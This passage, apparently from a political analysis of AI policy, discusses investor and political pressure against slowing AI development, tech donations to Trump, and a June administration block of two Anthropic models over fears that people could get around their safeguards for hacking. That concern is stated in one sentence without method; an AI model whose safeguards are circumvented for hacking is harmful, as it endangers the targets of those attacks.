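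That money may have mattered more than anyone's arguments. Amodei's point about unused value in existing models is a good answer to investors who fear that any slowdown would ruin them, but only if the whole industry slows together, since a company that stops alone can lose its customers to a better model. Investors who have paid for new data centers want them used, and so does the president, who told Huang's audience that about $20 trillion of investment was flowing into the country. Popper worried that planners would refuse to change course because it would waste the sacrifices people had already made. The pressure to continue is similar in AI, although the investors have mostly sacrificed money.

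Electoral politics explains Trump's support for data centers less well than it first appears. Data centers had become unpopular with voters in both parties because of their effects on electricity bills, water and farmland, and many candidates were distancing themselves, but Trump kept supporting them. If he had wanted only to please voters, he could easily have spoken in favor of slowing down. His stance may therefore reflect a real belief about China or the economy. It may also reflect his donors' interests. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund, and Altman personally gave the same amount. A group that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch had raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

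A few months earlier, in June, the administration had used export control law to block two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a couple of weeks. Officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards and use them for hacking. The administration blocked models from one of the country's leading AI companies during what it called a race with China, so Trump's officials will evidently accept a delay when they recognize a threat to national security. In September, Amodei was asking them to accept a delay because of what AI might do within a year.
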